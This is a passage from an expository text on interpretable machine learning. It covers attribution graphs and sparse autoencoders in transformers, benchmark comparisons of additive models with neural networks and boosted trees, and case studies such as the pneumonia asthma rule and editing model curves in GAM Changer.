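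The total effect can also be smaller than the direct one. Rushing and Nanda replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text. In their example, a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, because the rest of the model makes up for the other 0.3. They found this self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, though the amount varied widely from token to token. Perhaps 30% of the self-repair came from the change in normalisation.

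*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes another source of repair, in GPT-2 XL. Some heads copy a name from the text and raise its logit, and later heads lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. Removing the copying heads presumably leaves the later heads less to suppress, which offsets part of the damage. In a GAM, by contrast, deleting a curve changes the prediction by exactly the curve's height.

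Ranking components by their separate effects may not reveal how they work together either. *Explaining the Explainer*, a 2026 paper on transformers that search for mathematical formulas (not the earlier LIME paper of the same title), measured how much the logit changed when each component was disabled alone. The researchers then disabled every component and restored them in order of their effects. Restoring the first 50 brought no improvement, and the model needed nearly all its components to work properly.

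### What do the vectors mean?

Even an exact sum helps little if the reader can't tell what its terms mean. A term in the hospital's model belongs to age or diabetes, but the head in our example added (1.5, 1), and neither number stands for a named feature. Elhage and colleagues note that we could rotate all the vectors in the residual stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the predictions, so the separate entries have no special meaning.

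The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks tend to represent concepts as directions. If it holds, we can write a vector as

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of a concept and each a is the strength with which it is present. The logit is then approximately a₁(u · d₁) + a₂(u · d₂) + …, a sum whose terms we can name.

Finding the directions is difficult because networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units, which researchers call superposition. The directions must then overlap, since three directions in a plane, for example, can't all be at right angles to each other. A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, each multiplied by a strength. Its training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the strengths, which makes most of them zero, like the coefficients in a lasso.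 Researchers call the learned directions features. Unlike a patient's age, a learned feature has no name until someone studies the cases in which it is active and suggests one.

Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from steering, in which researchers add a concept's direction to a model's vectors while it runs. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) reports that this changes behaviour consistently across a range of models and tasks, but notes that steering needs only approximately linear structure within a small region. Many curved functions look straight over a short enough distance, so successful steering doesn't show that the hypothesis holds in general. Steering can also fail, which suggests that some concepts have no stable direction.

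There are also signs that learned features aren't natural units. In *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested 12 prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no learned feature that was active for all of them. Features also became more specific as the list of learned features grew longer, so what a reader finds depends partly on the list's length. Researchers can also misname features. From examples of text, Ameisen and colleagues thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it was actually for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9.

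### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use learned features to make the steps inside a transformer additive for one prompt at a time.

1. Train a set of learned features, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP layers. Each feature computes a weighted sum of the residual stream at one layer. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the feature adds to the outputs of that MLP layer and later ones.
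2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder.
3. Run the original model on the prompt, and hold its attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed.
4. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's, add the difference as an error term.

For this prompt, the sum that a learned feature compares with its threshold is then

a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + contributions from the tokens and error terms

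where each a is the strength of an earlier learned feature and each w is a fixed weight. The attribution graph draws every such contribution as an arrow. Another prompt has different attention patterns and generally different weights, so a graph, like a LIME explanation, describes one case.

Contributions add within each step but not from the prompt to the answer, because each feature has a threshold. If the threshold is 1, one contribution of 0.6 doesn't activate the feature, but two together do.

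The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows how the model uses several steps. A single additive step can't detect that two numbers add up to 5, for instance, and the test for additivity shows why:

input for 1 + 4, plus input for 2 + 3 = input for 1 + 3, plus input for 2 + 4

If both inputs on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, although those sums are 4 and 6. The model therefore needs intermediate features for combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. One path in the graph leads from this feature to sums ending in 5, and another leads to sums near 92. Together they favour 95. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which changed only the last digit. Reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, which is harder to explain.

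The graph reproduces the model's output exactly only because the error terms make up the difference. Without them, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, all of which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the reconstruction error was 21.7%, with an average of 235 learned features active per token. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error terms, which have no explanation.

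A replacement model could also match the original's outputs but work differently inside. To check this, Ameisen and colleagues changed learned features in the original model and compared the results with the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predicted and actual effects were fairly similar one layer after a change, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed whole groups of features in the layers where this had the largest effect, which makes the test easier to pass. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so these experiments couldn't reveal effects that work by changing attention.

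The largest gap in the graphs themselves is that they don't explain attention patterns. Asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the prompt but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that knowledge affects the answer through the attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues say that the graphs are essentially useless in many such cases. They also couldn't trace why the model refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a model may give a false answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

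Removing the less influential nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains. The smaller graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand to get a diagram that a person can follow.

### Networks designed for reading

One can change a network so that a sum describes it exactly, instead of approximating the finished network. Baroni and colleagues did this for normalisation in GPT-2 models. They replaced the varying divisor with a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little more after each replacement. Replacing all the divisors at once ruined the model.

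When fixed divisors replace normalisation, direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect, and its measured error in GPT-2 Small fell to zero. The models' loss on filtered test text rose by about 0.03 to 0.1, compared with losses of 2.4 to 2.8 for the best versions with normalisation. The largest model also became far too confident on a few unusual texts. Fixing the divisors doesn't make attention patterns or MLP layers additive, and a component's direct effect still differs from its total effect.

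Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, apply sparse autoencoders to tables of data. They first train an ordinary neural network, then train a sparse autoencoder on its last hidden layer. The autoencoder reconstructs that layer as Mᵀs, where s contains the strengths of the learned features and Mᵀ is a matrix. The network's output layer multiplies the reconstruction by another matrix, W, so

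class scores = W(Mᵀs) = (WMᵀ)s

and a single matrix of coefficients connects the learned features to the scores. Elhadri and colleagues retrain the output layer on the reconstructions and use the combined model for predictions. There is therefore no leftover error term, as there is in an attribution graph.

The combined model was about as accurate as the original network on all seven test datasets. The sum for an average prediction involved 3 learned features for spam emails, 29 for incomes and 115 for types of forest.

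A program names a learned feature by searching for a short rule that describes the training cases in which the feature is most active. In the income data, one rule covers unmarried people aged 37 or under with less than a certain level of education. The program can't find a rule for every learned feature, and Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and incomplete.

This weakens the claim that the model is fully interpretable. Nearly every neural network classifier ends in a weighted sum of hidden units, so the additive output layer isn't enough to make this one readable. A reader has to know what the learned features mean, and the rule in the income example covers only 61% of the cases in which its feature is strongly active. The rule also doesn't give the feature's strength, which the reader would need to multiply by the coefficient. To get that number, the reader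 has to run the hidden layers, which are as hard to read as those of any other network.

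## How much accuracy does a readable structure cost?

Fixing the divisors in GPT-2 raised its loss slightly. For tabular data, a modeller can go further and replace an unreadable model with an additive one, but this can lose accuracy. A model with only one-feature curves misses every interaction, and a model with some pair terms still misses the interactions it leaves out. Simplifying the curves can also discard real detail.

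### Three separate costs

The functional ANOVA shows how these costs add up. Suppose the features are independent, and the outcome is a fixed pattern plus random noise. The pattern's variance then splits into V₁ for the curves, V₂ for the pairs and V₃ for larger interactions. With unlimited data, these are the lowest average squared errors that different models can reach:

| Model | Lowest possible error |
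|---|---|
| Unrestricted | noise |
| Curves and all pairs | noise + V₃ |
| Curves only | noise + V₂ + V₃ |
| Simplified curves only | noise + V₂ + V₃ + average squared changes to the curves |

The loss of accuracy can vary greatly. On the web search and credit data of Ravina and colleagues, dropping interactions made the predictions noticeably worse, but then reducing the curves to five segments made almost no difference. Adding pair terms halved the EBM's error on Koike's bicycle data but hardly changed its accuracy on incomes. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model and gradually moving to more complex ones, which lets a modeller measure the change in accuracy at each step on held-out data.

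How much an interaction matters also depends on the noise. Suppose the interactions together have a variance of 1. If the noise also has a variance of 1, leaving out the interactions doubles the lowest possible error, from 1 to 2. If the noise has a variance of 30, the error rises only from 30 to 31.

With limited data, the additive model can even come out ahead, because it has less to learn. In least-squares regression, having to estimate the parameters adds about

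unexplained variance × number of parameters / number of cases

to the average squared error on new cases. Compare an additive model that has 50 parameters with a flexible one that has 500 and can also represent the interactions:

| Noise variance | Cases | Flexible model's error | Additive model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.05 | 2.01 |
| 30 | 10,000 | 31.50 | 31.16 |
| 30 | 100,000 | 30.15 | 31.02 |

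In the second row, the additive model predicts better even though it is wrong about the pattern. With ten times as many cases, it predicts worse.

An additive model loses the most accuracy when single features predict almost nothing by themselves. Suppose two neighbouring pixels form an edge when one is light and the other dark, and all four combinations are equally common. Each pixel is then light half the time, whether or not there is an edge, so the model's curve for each pixel is flat and its predictions are no better than chance. Adding a term for the pair solves this problem completely. But recognising a cat depends on many pixels at once, and a few pair terms are unlikely to be enough.

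People who prepare tabular data have often built some interactions into its columns before training starts. Body mass index is weight divided by height squared, so a curve for BMI replaces a heatmap for weight and height. An additive model given BMI may not need an interaction term that it would probably need if given only weight and height. Part of a readable model's accuracy can therefore come from how people designed its columns.

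### A review of 430 datasets

Seet and colleagues summarise the usual view that GAMs lose accuracy where large interactions dominate but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, checked this view against 143 published papers that had tested both on the same real data. The papers covered 430 datasets, nearly half of them from environmental and agricultural science.

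According to the papers themselves, the neural network was better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM on 19%, and neither on 9%. The rest gave no clear verdict, often because they were mainly about some other model. Doohan and colleagues therefore analysed the reported errors directly. For each dataset, they computed

log(GAM's error / network's error)

which is zero if the two are equally accurate and about 0.1 if the GAM's error is 10% higher. They then fitted a mixed-effects model:

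log ratio = constant + effects of year, field, dataset size and so on + a shift for each paper + remaining variation

The model needs a shift for each paper because results from the same paper share authors, methods and often similar data. These shifts accounted for 76% of the otherwise unexplained variation when papers measured error in the outcome's own units, and for 97% when they used AUC. How a team carried out its comparison may therefore have mattered more than anything the review could record about the dataset.

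Doohan and colleagues found that neither GAMs nor neural networks were consistently more accurate, which is a weaker finding than equal accuracy. Their conclusion relies on the constant, which describes only a reference case. For errors in the outcome's units, that case is an engineering or computing study from 2011 with at most 350 observations, five features and a network of six parameters. Even for that case, the 95% confidence interval runs from a GAM error about 35% lower than the network's to one 93% higher. A plot of all the results centres roughly on zero, but individual results vary a lot.

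The effect of dataset size was clearest for AUC. GAMs did better on datasets of up to 350 cases in studies from before 2017, and networks did slightly better on datasets of at least 2,800 cases in studies until about 2015, as we would expect if flexible models need more data. Neither difference was significant in later studies. Size had no significant effect on the other two measures among datasets of known size.

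Only 35% of the comparisons reported enough detail to count the network's parameters, and the median network among these had 21, not counting the input layer. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven features. The review is therefore good evidence that a GAM can compete with the small networks that applied researchers have typically used, but it doesn't compare GAMs with boosted trees or large pretrained networks.

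Other comparisons include stronger competitors. Billa et al. describe a systematic comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, which focused on GAMs, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but criticise it for leaving out other kinds of readable model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* cites David Hand's finding, from more than 15 years earlier, that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. The difference can still be noticeable. If guessing is wrong 30% of the time and a complex model 10%, a simple model with nine-tenths of the improvement is wrong 12% of the time, which is a fifth more mistakes than the complex model makes.

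### Additive models in current benchmarks

When Nori and colleagues introduced the EBM software in 2019, they presented EBMs as about as accurate as random forests and boosted trees. Newer benchmarks are less favourable to EBMs. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, hand-picked from 1,053. It tested most models with default settings, with the best of about 200 settings, and as an ensemble, which is a weighted average of several tuned versions.

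They rank the models by Elo, a rating system from chess. A model with d more points than another should beat it in a share of comparisons equal to

1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points by definition. These are four of the results:

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
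| EBM | 1,202 | 1,236 | 1,292 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 882 | 919 |

With default settings, EBMs and LightGBM are practically tied. After tuning and ensembling, LightGBM should win 80% of comparisons. Because LightGBM gains much more from tuning, someone who compared the two only at default settings could easily conclude that an EBM's readable structure doesn't reduce accuracy.

Even the EBM scores may come from models that can't be read as a single set of curves. By default, the benchmark averages eight copies of a model, each trained on a different part of the training data, and ensembling then combines models with different settings. An average of additive models is still additive in regression, but in classification, averaging probabilities instead of log-odds gives a function that isn't exactly additive on either scale. Averaging EBMs that use different feature pairs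 also gives a model with more heatmaps than any one of them.

Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, so Erickson and colleagues also report how far each model's error was from the lowest error on each dataset. On average, the lowest error was 14% below the tuned and ensembled EBM's, 8% below LightGBM's and 31% below the linear model's. By this measure, EBMs recover much, but not all, of the accuracy that a linear model loses.

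An average can also hide a large loss on a particular task. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have almost the same average rank among more than 40 entries, 24.9 and 24.8. The harmonic mean of the ranks, which gives more weight to very good ranks, is 13.2 for the EBM and 22.0 for LightGBM. So the EBM must have done very well on some datasets and rather badly on others, which is plausible if only some patterns are nearly additive. A hospital has to find out whether the patterns in its own data are.

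The most accurate models have changed since then. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the TabArena ranking from 10 June 2026, which gives TabPFN-3 1,673 points, LightGBM 1,433, EBMs 1,272 and linear models 962. TabPFN-3 should beat an EBM in about 91% of comparisons. It is a newer version of the pretrained network that TabDistill uses. Tabular foundation models like it take a new training table as input and make predictions without further training.

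Codesota describes the gap of about 160 Elo points between EBMs and LightGBM as what users give up for full interpretability. But the gap between EBMs and the best single model is now 400 points, so how much users give up depends on which other models they could have chosen. The gap to LightGBM was 240 points in 2025, but its narrowing doesn't show that EBMs improved, because Elo scores also depend on which other models are in the ranking.

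TabArena covers only datasets with 500 to 250,000 training cases for which a random split into training and test data is appropriate. *Beyond IID* (2026) extends the comparison to 142 datasets, including some where the model must make predictions for a hospital or country absent from the training data. Foundation models led or were competitive on most datasets of up to 100,000 rows, while boosted trees and ordinary neural networks did better on larger datasets and on new groups. The only additive model in the study was linear, so it is still unclear how well EBMs would do in a new hospital, where many buyers would use them.

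Erickson and colleagues also tested the datasets without adding new features, and acknowledged that adding them could change the ranking. If an expert added a few ratios like BMI, they might help an EBM more than they would help a model that can learn interactions by itself.

### Do many good models make a simple one likely?

A benchmark can test only the models that someone has trained. Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and their co-authors argue that an accurate simple model may well exist even if nobody has found it. They start from the Rashomon set, the models in a class that are nearly as good as the best one. They reason that if this set is large, it probably contains a simple model.

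One version of the argument is about counting. Suppose a share r of the models in a large class are nearly optimal, and m of the models in the class are simple. If the simple models are like random draws from the class, the chance that at least one of them is nearly optimal is

1 − (1 − r)^m

If five million simple models behave like random draws from all the models considered, the chance that at least one of them is nearly optimal is 99% when one model in a million is nearly optimal, but only 0.5% when one in a billion is.

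A second version relies on closeness instead of chance. Suppose every model in the large class has a simple model within a distance δ, and moving that far can raise the loss by at most K × δ. Then the simple model closest to the best model has a loss at most K × δ higher. If K × δ is within the chosen margin, that simple model belongs to the Rashomon set.

Noise makes the argument stronger. Suppose a hospital records the wrong yes-or-no outcome for a random share q of its patients. A model that is wrong about a share e of the true outcomes will seem to be wrong about

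q + (1 − 2q) × e

of them. If q is 0.3, true error rates of 5% and 15% turn into measured rates of 32% and 36%. The models now look much more alike, so more of them fall within any fixed margin of the best. Semenova and her co-authors add that noise makes complex models more likely to overfit, which leads modellers who check their results on held-out data to choose simpler ones.

But if the noise comes from errors in the records, the simpler model may still make three times as many real mistakes, and those errors hide most of the difference. If the outcomes themselves are partly random, the measured difference is the real one, and the simpler model loses only that small amount of accuracy.

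Both versions can fail when the task is to detect an edge between two pixels. Every additive model does no better than guessing on this task, no matter how many accurate complex models exist. The additive models are not like random draws, and none of them is close to an accurate model. Whether the assumptions hold depends on what kind of simplicity the reader wants and on what the features mean.

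Researchers can also rarely measure the Rashomon set of a large model class directly. Semenova and her co-authors suggest a practical sign that the set is large, namely that very different algorithms reach about the same accuracy. Rudin saw this in her work on the electricity grid, but the TabArena results suggest that it doesn't happen on every dataset. Even if a good simple model exists, finding it may take a long search, as it does for RiskSLIM's point cards.

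When many readable models predict about equally well, a modeller can choose among them by criteria other than accuracy. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) addresses which of several similarly accurate GAMs would best suit a particular user.

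## What do people find, and miss, when they inspect such models?

A readable model has an advantage over an equally accurate unreadable one only if people notice something important when they read it. The best-known example is a pneumonia study in which people noticed that asthma seemed to protect patients.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions compared machine learning methods for predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die. They wanted hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. According to Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, home treatment meant antibiotics and advice to call if the patient didn't feel better.

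*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a comparison of methods for predicting death from pneumonia. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

The rule was true of the patients in the data. Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) write only that researchers suspect earlier care was the reason.

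The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the patients who had asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received aggressive treatment that made pregnancy look protective. The team used logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the coefficient and change it.

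They could also have looked for the pattern in a network by running it twice for each patient, once with asthma and once without. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) tested a language model that could only query the clinical models. It found a deliberately reversed effect of age in all three attempts, but missed a reversed effect of visuospatial disorder in another model all three times. Queries can reveal such faults, although the effect of asthma in a network may differ from patient to patient.

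### Accurate for prediction, dangerous for triage

Suppose 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they get intensive care, and 25% would die if sent home. A model that predicts a 6% risk for them is correct as long as hospitals keep giving them intensive care. But if a hospital uses the model to send home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the actual risk for these patients rises to 25%.

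To decide whom to admit, the hospital needs to know each patient's risk with admission and without it. If nearly all patients with asthma went to intensive care, the records contain hardly any information about what happens to them at home. A more accurate method trained on the same records wouldn't solve this problem.

People noticed the asthma rule because it lowered the predicted risk when doctors expected asthma to raise it. Suppose intensive care had removed only part of the extra risk, so that the model added 0.2 to the log-odds for asthma when the correct number for untreated patients was 1.0. Doctors might well have accepted that number because it was positive. Readers who compare a model with their medical knowledge are likely to find reversed effects more easily than effects that are too small.

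### Other faults in the curves

Caruana and colleagues later trained a GA2M on data from the original project. The dataset had 46 features and covered 14,199 patients, 10.9% of whom died. The model had one curve per feature and ten heatmaps, and its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. It learned the asthma pattern again, and its curves showed several other surprising patterns.

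| Feature | What the curve does | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic lung disease, history of chest pain | Lowers the risk | Earlier or more aggressive care, as with asthma |
| Urea nitrogen recorded as 0 | Lowers the risk | Doctors didn't order the test for patients who seemed healthy |
| Heart rate of about 40 to 120 | Stays flat | The data contain no patients in this range |
| Age 67 | Jumps | Retirement, with changes in activity and insurance |
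| Age 86 | Jumps | Different treatment of the very old, or chance |
| Age above 100 | Falls | Very few patients |

Nobody seems to have noticed in the 1990s that chest pain and lung disease also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues didn't confirm the reasons in the table, and they recommend investigating further before anyone changes these two terms.

A reader can easily think of a plausible explanation for a curve, such as retirement for the jump at 67. The error bars around that age are fairly narrow, but Chang and colleagues later found that boosted trees can learn abrupt jumps from data generated by a smooth curve. Training on another sample of patients, as Caruana and colleagues suggest for the jump at 86, would help rule out chance. If the same jump appeared again, the reader would still have to find out whether retirement caused it.

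Some of the detail in the curves is probably real. Medical experts in the original study had divided the continuous features into ranges, such as ages 64 to 68 and 69 to 72. When Caruana and colleagues trained the GA2M on these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### Values that nobody recorded

Readers can trace a fault in the heart rate curve to missing data. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found that 91% of the pneumonia patients had no recorded heart rate and were entered in the dataset with a heart rate of 0. Most of these patients had normal heart rates. This left the EBM with examples of very slow and very fast heart rates, both high-risk, and none in between, so it predicted a raised risk for the range between them as well.

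A patient whose heart rate is recorded as 0 therefore gets −0.04 for it, while a patient recorded at 80 gets +0.22. If a hospital started entering everyone's heart rate, the model would overestimate the odds of death for patients with healthy heart rates by about 30%, since exp(0.26) is 1.30. Testing on held-out patients from the same dataset wouldn't reveal this, because none of them has a recorded heart rate in that range. Chen and colleagues point out that other kinds of model would probably make the same mistake, and that earlier users of the data had not noticed the gap. A histogram under the curve would also have shown the gap.

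Chen and colleagues also use the curves to test whether values are missing at random. They give missing values a separate code, such as −5 for a blood test that can't be negative, and look at the curve's height at that code. If values are missing purely at random, this group should have an average risk, so the height should be close to zero. Dividing the height by its standard error shows whether its difference from zero could easily be due to chance.

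They tried the new test on datasets from which they had removed some ages. With 30% of ages missing at random, it gave a false alarm in 0.5% of datasets, compared with 5.5% for a standard test. When ages were missing for a systematic reason, the new test detected this in 89% of datasets and the standard test in all of them. With only 10% of ages missing at random, the new test gave more false alarms than the standard one, 8% against 3.5%. The new test can also miss a systematic reason that is unrelated to the outcome.

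### Models with thousands of terms

A person can look through 56 graphs, but some models have too many terms for that. Caruana and colleagues also trained a GA2M with 4,456 terms to predict whether patients would return to a hospital within 30 days. They list the six terms that raise the risk most for each of three patients instead of showing the whole model.

One of these patients has a predicted probability of 93%, and judging by the list, the main reason is a large number of recent hospital stays. In log-odds, the six contributions add up to 1.49, but a probability of 93% is about 5.0 above the average readmission rate of 8.9%, so the six terms account for less than a third of the difference. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that six terms can't fully explain a prediction. The list is a reasonable start for a doctor who wants to understand one patient, but a fault like the asthma rule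 could easily go unnoticed among the other 4,450 terms.

### Editing a curve

Readers who find a fault in an additive model can change the curve directly. Chen and colleagues redrew the heart rate curve so that the normal range had about the same height as the code for missing values. Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program for such edits. Users can select part of a curve and drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, flatten it to the height of one of its ends, or force it to only rise or only fall.

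To make a curve rise, the program looks for the rising curve that changes the original least, giving more weight to bins with more patients. Suppose three neighbouring bins have heights of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2, and contain 100, 300 and 50 patients. The dip in the middle breaks the order, so the first two bins both get their weighted average:

(100 × 1.0 + 300 × 0.8)/400 = 0.85

The 300 patients in the dip now have a higher score, but the 100 patients before it have a lower one.

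A doctor on the team used GAM Changer to edit a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on records of 26,564 children. The risk curve had a peak at a body temperature of 96°F, which made no physiological sense, so the doctor replaced it with a straight line. The doctor also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, made the curve rise steadily from 104 to 105.5°F, and called removing unpredictable behaviour from a model "deeply safer". The concern is understandable, because a sick child whose temperature fell in one of the dips could miss out on care. But as the three bins show, forcing a curve to rise can also lower some children's scores, so someone should check which children are affected.

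The outcome in these data was whether a child was treated for sepsis, although Wang and colleagues describe the curve as the risk of dying from it. The model therefore learned partly what doctors did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the curve dips at 103°F because doctors were waiting to see whether fever medicine worked. Editing the curve to match how the disease behaves can make the score more useful, but it also moves the model away from the outcome it was trained to predict.

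For this reason, accuracy on held-out patients is a poor guide to whether an edit is right. Correcting the asthma term worsens predictions for patients who received intensive care, and those are the patients in the test data. GAM Changer shows how each edit affects accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected range, and for groups such as women. A user who relied on these numbers alone might undo the edit that makes the model safe for triage.

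The program also records each edit and the reason for it, and lets users undo edits. *GAM Changer* (2021), an earlier paper on the tool, calls for more research on how to audit and regulate model editing. Seven data scientists who tried the later version found it easy to use, but their opinions don't show whether edited models improve care.

### What an edit leaves behind

An edit changes only one curve, and the others may still contain part of the same pattern.

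Suppose the pneumonia model subtracts 0.6 from the log-odds for asthma and 0.2 for wheezing, and both numbers come from faster treatment. If we delete the asthma term, patients who wheeze still get the −0.2. If we remove asthma from the data and train again, the wheezing term takes over part of the missing effect. Suppose 60% of wheezing patients have asthma, compared with 10% of the others. By the formula for omitted features, which is exact for linear regression and only a rough guide for log-odds, the new wheezing term is

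−0.2 + (−0.6) × (0.6 − 0.1) = −0.5

| Model | Asthma | Wheezing | Patient with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Asthma term deleted after training | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Trained again without asthma | none | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Asthma term redrawn at +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |

It is therefore better to train with asthma in the data, so that its term absorbs as much of the pattern as possible, and then delete the term. Removing asthma before training hides the fault in the wheezing term, where readers are less likely to look for it. In a GA2M, the editor also has to check every heatmap that includes asthma. The editor can't determine from the data whether +0.5 is the right height, so that number has to come from medical knowledge or another study.

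GAM Changer helps somewhat with correlated features. When a user selects part of a curve, the program compares the patients in that range with all patients on every other feature, and lists the features with the largest differences first. A user who edits the curve for ages 81 to 87 can see, for instance, that the change affects women more than men. But the program doesn't adjust the other curves, so the user has to decide whether any of them also need editing.

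People have also edited models outside medicine. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes edits to an EBM for detecting overshooting tops, the domes above strong thunderstorms, in satellite images. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) used an EBM to imitate a neural network that controls an offshore wind farm to reduce the fees the farm pays when its output differs from its schedule.

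When Bruninx and colleagues inspected the EBM, they found that a surplus so far in a 15-minute period increased the model's power request. This makes sense if the surplus is part of a deliberate strategy, but it could also come from a wrong wind forecast. They replaced this term with an interaction and kept only effects that an expert could justify. In simulations on historical data, the average cost per period was 3.22 euros per megawatt without control, 0.36 with the full EBM and 0.63 with the revised version, 75% more than with the full one.

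### Experiments with apartment prices

These cases show that people can find faults by reading a model, but they don't show how many faults the readers missed. Researchers can measure this in an experiment by choosing cases where they know the model is wrong.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The smaller of the two models was

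price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

and the larger one used six more features. For the test apartments, the two models gave nearly always the same rounded prediction, so differences between the groups came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed the prediction best, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula.

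Being able to predict the model's output didn't help people use it better. On ordinary apartments, people followed the visible two-feature model no more closely than the hidden eight-feature one. Participants with any model did better than those without one, but on average they would have done even better by accepting its predictions.

The researchers also included an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, which is far too high, because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Surprisingly, participants who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than those who couldn't. The paper's statistics imply that the average difference in the first experiment was only about $37,000.

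| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

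Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to look at that they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, since a simple warning made the difference disappear. The researchers suggest software flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate first, and hide the formula until someone asks for it.

The participants were members of the public pricing one apartment after another, not experts checking a model before its release. The researchers read the model as such experts would when they designed the three-bathroom apartment, using the coefficients to work out where the model would fail. They found the fault easily because they were looking for one, while many participants saw the same formula and didn't use it that way.

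A hospital could therefore benefit from having experts read its model in advance, even if showing the curves to doctors at the bedside didn't help. The experiments don't establish either claim for doctors or for models with curves, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ with other users and tasks.

### Reading curves and heatmaps

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested people on additive models with interactions. It introduces a model called CALM, which replaces heatmaps with several curves for the same feature. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 in the morning, the hour adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off.

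The researchers asked 25 people how a prediction would change when the hour changed. Participants answered 54% of the questions correctly with CALM's curves and 34% with a GA2M's curve and heatmaps. The 13 participants who called themselves advanced or expert in machine learning scored higher than the whole group with CALM's curves (65%) but not with the GA2M's plots (31%).

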